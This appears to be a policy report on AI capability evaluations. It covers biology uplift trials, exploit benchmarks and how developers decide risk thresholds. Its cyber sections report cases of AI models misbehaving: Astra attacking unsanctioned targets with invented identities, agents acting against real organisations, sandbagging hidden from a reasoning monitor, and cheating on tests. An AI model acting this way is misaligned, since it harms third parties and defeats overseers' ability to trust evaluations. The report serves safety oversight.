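In a November 2026 report quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic described an exercise in which participants used Claude Mythos 5.2 in two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants said it would have been impossible to complete the task within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the rare earths scenario. Graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions. The corresponding estimate for Claude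 Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published seven weeks earlier, reported that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in biological and chemical tests.

Participants who used all sixteen hours, or two working days, worked about seven and a half times as fast as the graders would expect without the model. But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the model has mainly helped people produce unworkable plans faster. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 is very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging what is new and which technical details matter, and left the model below CB-2.

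The 13 of 16 figure is also less precise than it looks. It is 81%, but a different 16 people might have given a different answer. A standard way to express this, the Wilson interval, includes every true share *p* that satisfies

|0.8125 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/16)

The right-hand side is the distance from *p* within which about 95% of samples of 16 should fall. That distance would be about 24 percentage points if the true share were 57%, and about 12 points if it were a little over 93%, in both cases just enough to reach 81%. The result is therefore compatible with a true share from about 57% to 93%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the formula assumes that participants answered independently, and people on the same team would have had similar experiences with the model.

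The participants were also guessing about something they had not tried. A comparison group would have shown how many people could finish in 16 hours without the model. In *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, which covers the previous Mythos model, MCNAIR urged Anthropic to expand its tests with human participants and to work with outside groups on new tests.

Teams reported significant practical problems, some caused by the software around the model, so they might have done better with better tools. Mowshowitz thinks someone will eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses, and he doubts that Anthropic's method would detect this in advance.

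### Novices at a computer and in a laboratory

In February 2026, two research groups published trials with novices, the people the CB-1 and High thresholds mainly concern. The results seem to conflict.

Zhang and colleagues tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments on eight sets of biology problems at a computer. Ten had backgrounds outside science and engineering, such as English or philosophy, and alternated between working with and without AI models. The other 47 had technical backgrounds, and most did a single long task either with or without them. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

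On three of the four problem sets with an expert comparison, novices with models also outscored experts who had only the internet. This comparison somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question. Some of the novices also had experience testing language models, which a typical beginner would not have. But neither point explains the fourfold difference between novices with models and novices without them.

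*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial with 153 participants, mostly undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to models and the internet, and 76 to have the internet alone. The models had no safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. The researchers gave them goals and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions. Those judging the results did not know who had used a model.

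Four people with models (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, which was the study's main outcome, compared with five people without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

| | Computer trial (Zhang and colleagues) | Laboratory trial (Hong and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 | 153 |
| Time | Up to 13 hours on a task | Up to 156 hours over eight weeks |
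| Models | OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and others | Mid-2025 models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| What researchers scored | Accuracy of answers | Completion of three central tasks |
| Ratio, with model to without | 4.16 | 0.79 |
| 95% confidence interval | 2.63 to 6.87 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

The trials measured different skills. A task at a computer requires only a correct answer, which a model can often supply. Models working alone often outscored the novices using them, so in many cases a participant could have done better by copying the model's answer. A laboratory task also requires the participant to recognise the answer as correct, find the right materials, carry out the step by hand and notice if something has gone wrong.

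Laboratory work also requires every step to succeed, which makes a moderate benefit from a model hard to detect. If each of three independent steps works 40% of the time, 6.4% of people finish all three, or about five in a group of 77. If a model raises the rate for each step to 48%, 11% finish, or eight or nine people. In a trial of this size, that difference could easily arise by chance. Researchers would need roughly 350 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling, from 6% to 12%.

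Hong and colleagues therefore looked for smaller signs of progress. In growing cells, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Across the last four tasks, a larger share of that group got through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When they pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that models multiply the chance of success in a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. It is still the best available estimate of how much mid-2025 models helped beginners in a laboratory. The models probably helped somewhat, but probably less than tripled the chance of success.

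### How much protection hands-on skill gives

Many people are reassured by the difference between getting advice and doing lab work. If would-be attackers mainly lack tacit knowledge, such as what healthy cells look like or how firmly to press a pipette, better answers from a chatbot will not supply it.

There is good evidence that carrying out a written plan in the laboratory is a real obstacle. Anthropic writes that even a perfect written procedure in its Mythos Preview trial would leave a significant gap between plan and execution, because the work is hard even for experts. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because videos show the hand movements involved. Participants who used the models more, or uploaded more photographs for them to examine, were not clearly more likely to succeed in growing cells.

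But the laboratory trial also contains evidence that models can help with practical skill. They seem to have helped most with growing cells, which is a hands-on task. They did worst on a task that required participants to choose DNA sequences and materials, because the models often got these wrong. Those errors were failures of knowledge and reasoning, at which models have improved quickly, and had little to do with dexterity. A model that made fewer such errors might have produced a different result with the same beginners.

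The difficulty of the tasks without AI is also easy to overstate. Five people with little laboratory experience and no AI completed the three central tasks in eight weeks. They had a well-stocked laboratory and an inventory of materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. But an attacker might also have more time, a team, or someone to ask, none of which the participants had. The trial measured the value of a model within that setting, and the 5% figure is not the chance that a beginner with a chatbot could make a weapon.

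A lack of hands-on skill probably limited how much the models of mid-2025 helped beginners. Whether it still does depends on how much of the difficulty is in knowing what to do next rather than in doing it. OpenAI treats Astra as High partly because of its troubleshooting scores, but writes that further laboratory studies might change that conclusion. Anthropic is supporting longer studies of tacit knowledge and laboratory skill.

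### Testing last year's models

Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work on 22 August 2025 and published in February 2026, which is quick for a trial of this kind. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and by November Anthropic had moved from Claude Opus 4 to Mythos 5.2. As a result, few people would now choose to use the models in the largest public trial of the ability that matters most for CB-1 and High.

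Developers partly fill the gap with quicker tests. If a new model makes fewer of the mistakes that held back the 2025 participants, they can reasonably expect more uplift from it. But nobody knows how test results translate into uplift. A model that beat 94% of experts on a virology test gave beginners, at best, modest help in the laboratory, so a score of 57% on the same test could mean much more help or hardly any.

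Users are also changing. In the laboratory trial, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups had taken a four-hour course in using the models before the trial. People who use AI every day may now get considerably more out of the same model. Zhang and colleagues found that novices left much of their models' ability unused, so uplift could rise without a new model being released.

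The comparison group is also becoming harder to create. Anthropic measures uplift against the tools of 2023, but search engines now put AI answers above their results. Zhang and colleagues had to tell participants to use a special search tab that omits those answers. Hong and colleagues blocked AI services on the study's computers and network, but four people in their internet group still admitted to occasionally using AI.

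A government could reduce the delay by funding an ongoing trial, with a laboratory, a fixed set of harmless tasks and a steady supply of new participants, and adding each major model as it appears. Companies have little reason to do this on their own, since a trial takes months and they will not delay a release for it. The results would still come after a model had gone on sale. But they would show how well the quick tests predict performance in the laboratory, which anyone needs to know before treating a benchmark score as evidence of danger or safety.

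## How the ability to find software flaws is tested

Testers can let a model carry out a cyberattack to see whether it succeeds, but they can't let one help build a biological weapon for the same purpose. They install the target software on their own machines and set the model a goal, such as reading a file that the software should protect. If the model returns the file's contents, the attack worked, and a program can confirm this in seconds.

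The tests measure how well a model can find flaws, which are mistakes in the software, and how well it can exploit them, which means turning them into working attacks. Epoch AI, a research organisation, points out that an attacker needs both abilities. Defenders mainly need the first, so a model that found flaws well but exploited them badly would help defenders more than attackers.

### Flaws that people have already fixed

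Developers used to rely on capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model breaks into a small practice system to retrieve hidden text, but these have become too easy. In early 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview 35 such puzzles ten times each, and the model solved all of them every time.

Researchers now build harder tests from flaws that maintainers have already fixed in real software. They install a version from before the fix and ask the model to exploit the flaw. ExploitBench, by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code in web pages. A program scores each attempt on 16 steps, from triggering the flaw to running any code the attacker chooses.

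*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported in May that Mythos Preview reached the last step on 21 of the 41 flaws, with six attempts at each. In September, GPT-6 Astra got a full score with five attempts at each, even on the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried. OpenAI ran it with the access it gives approved defenders, which is less restricted than the ordinary product.

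OpenAI thinks the perfect score may be inflated, because Astra could have read about these flaws during training. In one task the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, but recalled a different old flaw and used that to break in. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the people who could fix them. It cannot have memorised those two, so the ability is real even if memory explains part of the perfect score.

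A success rate can also hide how narrow a skill is. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 50 groups of crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser and asked it to build an exploit, starting from a different group each time. Nearly every successful run used the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed them, the model still beat its predecessors, but across both versions of the test it exploited only four distinct flaws. The test also left out some of the browser's outer defences.

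Other scoring rules make a model look less dangerous than it is. ExploitGym, a larger benchmark of 898 fixed flaws, gives credit only if the model exploits the intended one. Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times under that rule, within a two-hour limit and with some security protections off. In another 69 cases it broke in through a different flaw, which earned no credit even though the danger to the system's owner would be the same.

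### Simulated networks

An attack usually involves more than breaking into one program. To test the other stages, UK AISI builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks of many machines that a model must work through in order. One of them imitates a company network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed the full attack in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed it. Mythos Preview got through 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

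The simulated company had no defenders watching the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended businesses once it had access to their networks. UK AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended business.

In April, Mythos Preview failed on the institute's other range, which imitates industrial equipment. By 22 May it had solved that one too, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), so the failure could have reassured a government for only about six weeks. UK AISI had hinted at this by reporting that the model's results were still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process. A failed test of this kind shows that a model did not succeed within a given limit, and an attacker may let the model process more text.

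The institute also tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a person would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing almost sixfold a year. The estimate three months earlier was a doubling every eight months, or slightly less than threefold growth a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* adds that the newest models are starting to exceed what these tests can measure.

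### Searching real software

The most convincing test is to have a model look for flaws in software that people use today. The testers then report any flaws privately to the maintainers. By convention, they wait 90 days before publishing a flaw, or about 45 days after a fix if one comes sooner, so that users have time to update.

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave its model Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical in severity. By late May, outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of these serious reports. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real flaws and 1,094 (62.4%) were as severe as the model had rated them, so the model was better at finding flaws than at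 judging their severity. Anthropic estimates that the search found nearly 3,900 serious flaws, which assumes that the unchecked reports are about as accurate as the checked ones.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Schneier (2026) finds something "fishy" in the data, complains that Anthropic withholds the details and asks everyone to trust it, and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. The complaint about secrecy is reasonable. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws, but the secrecy would also hide any exaggeration, at least for 90 days.

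Whether Mythos Preview is better depends on the ability in question. Anthropic agrees that many public models can already find large numbers of flaws. The evidence for a jump is strongest in exploiting flaws, where ExploitBench checked the results and Epoch AI also saw a major advance after collecting about fifteen cyber benchmarks. Schneier's claim about finding flaws could be mostly right without weakening that result. Some evidence counts against his claim, though, since Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one Firefox release with Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier release with Opus 4.6.

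OpenAI's main evidence on Astra also came from current software. Its experts asked the model to break into a widely used browser and an operating system, both hardened against attack. They monitored it for safety but gave no hints. Astra had the source code, web access and up to 64 helper agents. It found new flaws in the browser and had a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that the copy it had attacked lacked some protections that the public version has, and Astra adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control within 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the maintainers and has not named the products.

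OpenAI also had an outside security company, Irregular, test the model. The results below include both companies' tests.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench (run by OpenAI) | Work out how a program functions without its source code, best of four tries | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench (OpenAI) | Exploit flaws in software like that in OpenAI's own systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
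| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Reach a security goal in current software or devices, with no planted flaw | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Carry out an attack with many stages | 27% | 59% |
| Evasion challenges (Irregular) | Avoid detection | 51% | 52% |

Astra improved at almost everything except avoiding detection, which UK AISI's ranges did not require because they were undefended. An attack by Astra on a company with a competent security team might therefore be less successful than the other rows suggest.

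Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes new flaws in a widely used database, a browser and a mobile phone, but no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI reports two attacks on hardened targets. The companies may have used different standards for "hardened", or OpenAI's experts may have given the model more time and computing power. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the products are unnamed. Irregular also sorted its challenges by expected difficulty, but Astra solved 39% of the hard ones and only 30% of the medium ones, so even specialists are not very good at predicting what these models will find difficult.

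### What UK AISI found about Astra

UK AISI's findings in the Astra system card concern the model's behaviour rather than its skill. The institute set Astra difficult cyber challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went outside the task and attacked targets on the simulated internet, for example by inventing identities to get malicious code accepted into a public software project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs.

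OpenAI had tested for something similar by planting tempting targets near an assigned task. Sol pursued them in 56% of runs and Astra never did. But UK AISI reported in a post of 28 September that Astra made unsanctioned attacks in the institute's simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, so good conduct in one test evidently doesn't guarantee it in another. Astra also often suspected that it was in a simulation, so neither result reliably predicts what it would do on a real network.

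Running these tests can cause harm. In July 2026 UK AISI tested several models with the developers' cyber filters off and the internet on. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, though the institute found no resulting damage. The Record noted that this was the third disclosure in three weeks of cyber tests affecting real systems. Any government that tests such models needs containment and live monitoring, and UK AISI is now adding both.

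UK AISI also found that Astra can solve much harder problems than Sol without writing out its reasoning, and that it has more control over what its written reasoning reveals. This affects how much anyone can learn from a low score. UK AISI did not test whether Astra escapes monitoring, but OpenAI did a related test. It told Astra to get questions about dangerous knowledge wrong on purpose and hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of Sol's.

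A model can therefore fake inability or cheat its way to a high score. UK AISI found cheating in all its cyber capability tests. But a maintainer who receives a working attack on current software can reproduce it, which makes the benchmark score nearly irrelevant. Biological tests offer no such check. Astra stayed below OpenAI's Critical level in biology because it scored too low on four tests, and those scores would be unreliable if it had deliberately underperformed. OpenAI has seen Astra hide its ability in this way only when told to.

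### Recognising the same moment in biology

SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that governments had a clearer warning in cybersecurity than they will get in biology. Security experts had watched models pass recognised milestones for years. Cyber abilities also take effect immediately, whereas biological harm still depends on someone's work in a laboratory. SecureBio therefore expects dangerous biological ability to appear as a gradual increase in uplift, with no clear threshold. Governments could notice it late and be unsure how to interpret it.

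There is much stronger proof that models can attack software than that they can help beginners do dangerous biology. Astra produced a working attack on a current browser in 41 hours. The eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues could not settle how much models help beginners, if at all. Scores on SecureBio's index, which combines several biological benchmarks, are clearly rising. But a reader of SecureBio's essay asked how a higher score would prove that a non-expert is more dangerous in a real laboratory, and nobody can currently show that it does.

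The cyber case was less clear-cut than SecureBio suggests. Anthropic had no cyber threshold for Mythos Preview to cross. Cheng and colleagues write that when the model came out, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure its ability. Months later, OpenAI and Irregular still reported different results against hardened targets. Cyber ability also comes in degrees, as ExploitBench's 16 steps show, but it has the advantage that a tester can check each step.

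The prediction that recognition will come later in biology is also only half right. Developers declared biological crossings first, starting in May 2025, because they could not rule out that their models had crossed the threshold. OpenAI did not rate a model High in cybersecurity until February 2026. Cybersecurity then rose to the top of the US government's AI agenda because Mythos Preview had found flaws in software that everyone uses. If governments wait for a comparable demonstration in biology, they will be late, since it would be an attack or something close to one.

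Some of these testing methods also work for biology. Using fresh material guards against memorisation in both fields, and OpenAI uses 20 recent flaws for software and unpublished laboratory data for biology. Governments can also compare models from different countries on one test, as CAISI did when it ran ExploitBench on Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and on US models with their outer safeguards off. SecureBio wants standard biological tests that would allow the same comparison.

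The parts of biology done on a computer are the most similar to cybersecurity. SecureBio tested whether Astra could get round the checks that identify hazardous DNA orders. A version without biological safeguards scored about the same as Sol's, but it was the first to give an answer that earned full marks. Experts doubted that this answer would work reliably in practice. A weakness in these checks is much like a software flaw. Testers can report it to the people who run the checks, who can then fix it without anyone making anything dangerous.

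### Telling the people who can fix it

Most biological weaknesses can't be patched the way software flaws can. Vaccines and treatments take much longer to develop than a software fix, and nobody can prepare them for every pathogen a model might suggest.

This changes the consequences of a mistake. If a government gives defenders early access to a model because it may have crossed a cyber threshold, and the model turns out to be weaker than feared, the defenders will still have fixed whatever flaws it found. If a government restricts a model's biological abilities and the model turns out to be harmless, researchers will have lost a useful tool and the public may have gained little. But waiting for certainty is also more dangerous in biology, because the harm could not be repaired quickly. Governments should therefore decide in advance which indirect results will be enough to act on, for instance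 a given level of success in harmless laboratory work together with expert ratings above a fixed mark.

Governments also need different ways to check evidence about cyber and biological capabilities. In cybersecurity, a government can ask maintainers whether the reported flaws are real, and the public can usually see the details once users have installed the fix. Biological details may never be safe to publish, so outsiders will find it hard to check a company's claim that its model is below a biological threshold unless a few trusted reviewers can see the full results. Someone has to appoint those reviewers before the model is ready for release.

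## How a crossing is decided when the evidence is uncertain

Tests often leave doubt about whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a developer needs a rule for doubtful cases. It can declare a crossing only when tests show that the model has the dangerous ability, or whenever tests fail to rule the ability out. The second rule catches more dangerous models but also restricts more harmless ones.

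### Both rules in use

Anthropic used the second rule for Claude Opus 4. When it released the model in May 2025 with stricter protections, Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. Its policy at the time called for these protections unless Anthropic had established that a model was "sufficiently far below" the threshold. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4 under the older, lighter standard. It also kept the option of loosening Opus 4's protections if later tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

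A year later, in June 2026, Anthropic extended this precaution to Mythos 5, writing that it was hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1 and that it would treat this one as passing "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary". A CB-1 label therefore means that nobody has shown the model to be safe in this respect, which is much weaker than showing that it is dangerous.

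OpenAI also acted before it was sure. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, drew on tests of Astra from the previous few days. The company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical ability. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements but continued to develop the model under tighter controls. A week later, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also slowing Astra's release.

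On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the definition. If it had waited until then to act, it would have handled a Critical model under its old controls for more than three weeks. This is only one case, and a precaution that proved unnecessary would have attracted much less attention.

For CB-2, Anthropic applied something closer to the first rule. Its strongest evidence that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold came from an exercise in protecting rice from an engineered fungus. Six biologists with PhDs each spent 16 hours working with an expert in using language models. Three of the teams included a specialist in plant disease. Two of the other three teams beat all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility.

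This is close to what CB-2 describes, a model that makes up for a missing specialist. But every team had the model, so the exercise cannot show that specialists would normally have won this task. There were also only six teams, and if all had been equally good, teams without a specialist would still have taken the top two places one time in five.

The evidence against a crossing was mostly about the model's judgement. Mythos 5 rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it continued with plans after identifying flaws in them. In a separate trial, five teams used it to plan a catastrophic biological scenario, and every plan had at least one critical gap. Anthropic added that models tend to do worse in real work than on well-defined tests, and that getting the best out of them takes expertise in both science and language models. The point about expertise is less reassuring for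 CB-2 than for CB-1, because CB-2 concerns a team with millions of dollars, which could hire people with that expertise.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was near the CB-2 threshold but had not crossed it, and called this a "much less clear" judgement than for earlier models. It also thought the model could probably speed up well-resourced teams working on novel biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success. The test Anthropic applied to Opus 4 in 2025 required a model to be "sufficiently far below" the threshold, so it would probably have counted Mythos 5 as having crossed.

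The finding barely changed what the public could do with Fable 5, because Anthropic launched it with almost all biology requests blocked. It mattered more to governments, since a CB-2 crossing calls for Anthropic to advise policymakers. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that he no longer takes such thresholds literally. He expects a leading company to apply safeguards to a model that is obviously risky but technically below the threshold, and to change the threshold if a model crosses it harmlessly. He would prefer companies to honour their thresholds even when that seems pointless, because otherwise advance commitments mean little.

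### When protection is worth its cost

A developer should protect a model when

*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the model has really crossed the threshold, *L* is the expected loss that protection would prevent if it has, and *C* is the cost of the protection.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that an unprotected model past the threshold would raise the chance of a catastrophic attack in the next year by 1 in 10,000, and that the attack would do $20 trillion of damage. Then *L* is $2 billion. If tests leave a 20% chance that the model has crossed, the expected loss is $400 million. Protection that costs $100 million is clearly worth having, although the model is probably below the threshold. A change in any of the three terms can reverse the answer:

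| Case | *p* | *L* | *p* × *L* | *C* | Protect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | $2 billion | $400 million | $100 million | Yes |
| Better tests are reassuring | 4% | $2 billion | $80 million | $100 million | No |
| The attack would do a fifth of the damage | 20% | $400 million | $80 million | $100 million | No |
| Protection blocks much more legitimate work | 20% | $2 billion | $400 million | $500 million | No |
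| The developer counts only its own losses | 20% | $100 million | $20 million | $100 million | No |

The break-even chance is *C* divided by *L*. At the starting point it is 5%, which is low enough that a developer should act when it cannot rule the ability out. If *L* were only $110 million, the break-even chance would be 91%, and it would make sense to wait until tests showed the ability. Neither rule is right for every threshold, because the choice between them depends on the costs and losses involved.

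The last row of the table shows why a company and the public can disagree without either making a mistake. A company worth $1 trillion cannot lose more than $1 trillion, even if the attack does $20 trillion of damage. At the same odds, its expected loss is $100 million, so it would break even on protection only if it were certain that the model had crossed the threshold. Companies often do more than this calculation suggests, because their staff care about the harm or they expect a scandal to bring regulation, but a government should not count on that.

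The public also bears costs that the company can ignore. If blocking biology requests delays medical research worth $250 million, the total cost of protection rises to $350 million. That is still below $400 million, but not by much. A government that considered only the possible attack would protect too much.

Competition weakens a company's financial reason to add safeguards. If a rival sells an equally capable model without them, attackers can switch to it. A developer's own safeguards might then prevent only a tenth of the original loss. After allowing for the doubt about whether the model has crossed the threshold, that comes to $40 million, less than the $100 million the safeguards cost. Every developer can reason this way about the others, so none of them adds safeguards. A rule that applies to all developers avoids this problem.

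Mowshowitz describes estimates Anthropic has published of the risk from novel weapons. Anthropic put the chance that a given threat actor makes a serious attempt at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, on purpose or by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per decade for each actor. The overall figures he reports run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is consistent with there being about ten actors.

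Mowshowitz thinks several of these numbers are too low, especially the chance of accidental release. Even without his objections, the highest estimate is 400 times the lowest. These estimates cover the whole danger, not just the part a particular model adds, but *L* can hardly be more certain than they are. More tests of the model might move *p* from 20% to 40%, which matters much less than a factor of 400. Governments can help estimate *L*, because their intelligence agencies probably know more than any AI company about how many groups are trying to make such weapons.

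### The outside review of Mythos 5.1

Anthropic reached the same two findings for Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. MCNAIR reviewed the CB-2 finding from the public evidence and agreed that the model had probably not crossed the threshold, but had several objections to how Anthropic reached that conclusion.

The finding depended heavily on the opinions of possibly fewer than ten experts, and only three judged the model's help with chemical weapons. A panel this small can make it hard to declare a crossing. Anthropic's rule for Claude Mythos Preview required top ratings from at least three experts, so a panel of three would have to be unanimous.

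MCNAIR also thought that one automated test might have understated the model's ability because people had more resources. In this test, people and models design RNA sequences from a small set of measurements. People had two to three hours, while the model had a similar time limit and one million tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. MCNAIR priced the tokens at $50 and a suitable scientist at $150 to $250 an hour. At those rates the human effort was worth $300 to $750, or six to fifteen times as much as the tokens, not counting the specialised chip the model also had. MCNAIR itself estimated that people had two to ten times the model's resources.

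The complaint about the $50 allowance is fair, since an attacker with millions of dollars would spend more, but it probably does not overturn the finding. Mythos 5 had already outperformed 90% of the human participants at the prediction part of the test with that allowance, and Anthropic still kept it below CB-2 because its ideas were weak and its judgement was poor. A larger budget might improve its ideas and judgement too, but this test would not show that.

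The most important objection for governments is that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of the model's biological and chemical abilities. It had given outside groups a nearly final version to test for other dangers, such as the ability to act autonomously. MCNAIR could therefore check whether the conclusion followed from the published evidence, but not whether that evidence was complete.

### Warning levels between the thresholds

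To conclude that a model has crossed CB-2, a company needs evidence about nearly the whole process of making a weapon, which nobody can ethically test from end to end. But a single missing step is enough to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it, so even an honest company will lean towards that finding.

One proposal made in response to the Mythos 5 finding would keep CB-1 and CB-2 and add warning levels between them. Each level would cover one obstacle to making a weapon and depend on something a company can measure, such as how long a team takes to finish a stage or how often a person has to correct the model. The company would commit in advance to what it would do at each level. Partial evidence would then count in favour of more protection, and the company would have to justify doing nothing.

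Google DeepMind already has alert thresholds and tracked levels, and Anthropic already sets marks for individual tests. But passing one of Anthropic's marks shows only "notable" ability and does not by itself trigger any protection.

The proposal does not specify the levels, and the available measurements show how hard it would be to choose them. Graders of the rice exercise thought the teams' two days of work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, or 20 to 47 times as long. Whether the model crossed a warning level of 30 would therefore depend on which grader the company believed. In the November bacteriophage exercise with Mythos 5.2, the speed-up was only about seven and a half times. Mythos 5 would have crossed a warning level of ten, but its stronger successor would not have, because the two exercises used different tasks. Companies would need to repeat the same task with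 every model, and replace it once models could do it easily.

Speed can also be the wrong thing to measure, because finishing some stages faster does not help a team that still cannot complete another essential stage. However, Mowshowitz points out that help with a single bottleneck could be decisive for a group missing only one skill. This is a good argument for separate warning levels for each stage, but a company would have to know which stages hold back real attackers, and that is mostly guesswork.

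Warning levels would work best with responses that impose little burden. Under the decision rule, such responses are worth taking even when a crossing is unlikely. A company could agree that a first warning level triggers a confidential notice to the government and an outside review, and save wide restrictions on biology for stronger evidence. False alarms would then do little damage, and governments would have learned that Mythos 5 was near the threshold, however Anthropic classified it.

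### Who checks the finding

An outside group can check a company's finding by testing the model, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra, or by reviewing the company's reasoning. To review the reasoning properly, the group needs to see what the company left out of its public report.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did this for part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it saw a draft of the company's internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk was very low, based partly on its own tests and on information that came out later, but found the report's evidence "inadequate to establish this".

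METR and MCNAIR both agreed with a conclusion but criticised the case for it. This is only mildly reassuring, because a company that reaches the right answer on thin evidence may get the next one wrong, particularly if the next model is closer to the threshold. METR's review also contains little about biology, since it concerned models that could automate research in important fields. Anthropic counts weapons development among those fields, but METR did not assess whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

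MCNAIR cites SecureBio's report on a recent Anthropic risk report as a model for what outside assessors could do: see all the unpublished data behind a finding, ask follow-up questions and publish their own conclusions. MCNAIR wants assessors to do this for every major release, including Mythos 5.1.

Developers gave outsiders more access in late 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. These groups mostly study models' behaviour and internal workings,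 and none is a biosecurity organisation, so the agreements probably do little to check biological findings.

Access of this kind could still catch mistakes that a reader of reports would miss. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that for eleven months after Anthropic first used its biological classifiers in May 2025, they did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the company's models. About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it raised its estimate of the risk in February 2026 from "very low" to "low".

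The February report had not considered those platforms. A reviewer who checked only the report's arguments would have missed the omission, but someone with access to the company's systems might have noticed it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an outside review of these reports, but it had not done so for the August one.

### How much weight a declaration can bear

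A government should interpret a company's declaration according to the rule the company used to make it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30% of new frontier models have crossed a threshold. A cautious company declares a crossing for 95% of the models that have crossed and 40% of those that have not. A company that waits for proof declares a crossing for 50% of the models that have crossed and 5% of those that have not.

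| Company's rule | Chance the model has crossed if the company declares it | Chance the model has crossed if the company does not |
|---|---|---|
| Declare if tests cannot rule it out | 50% | 3% |
| Declare only if tests show it | 81% | 18% |

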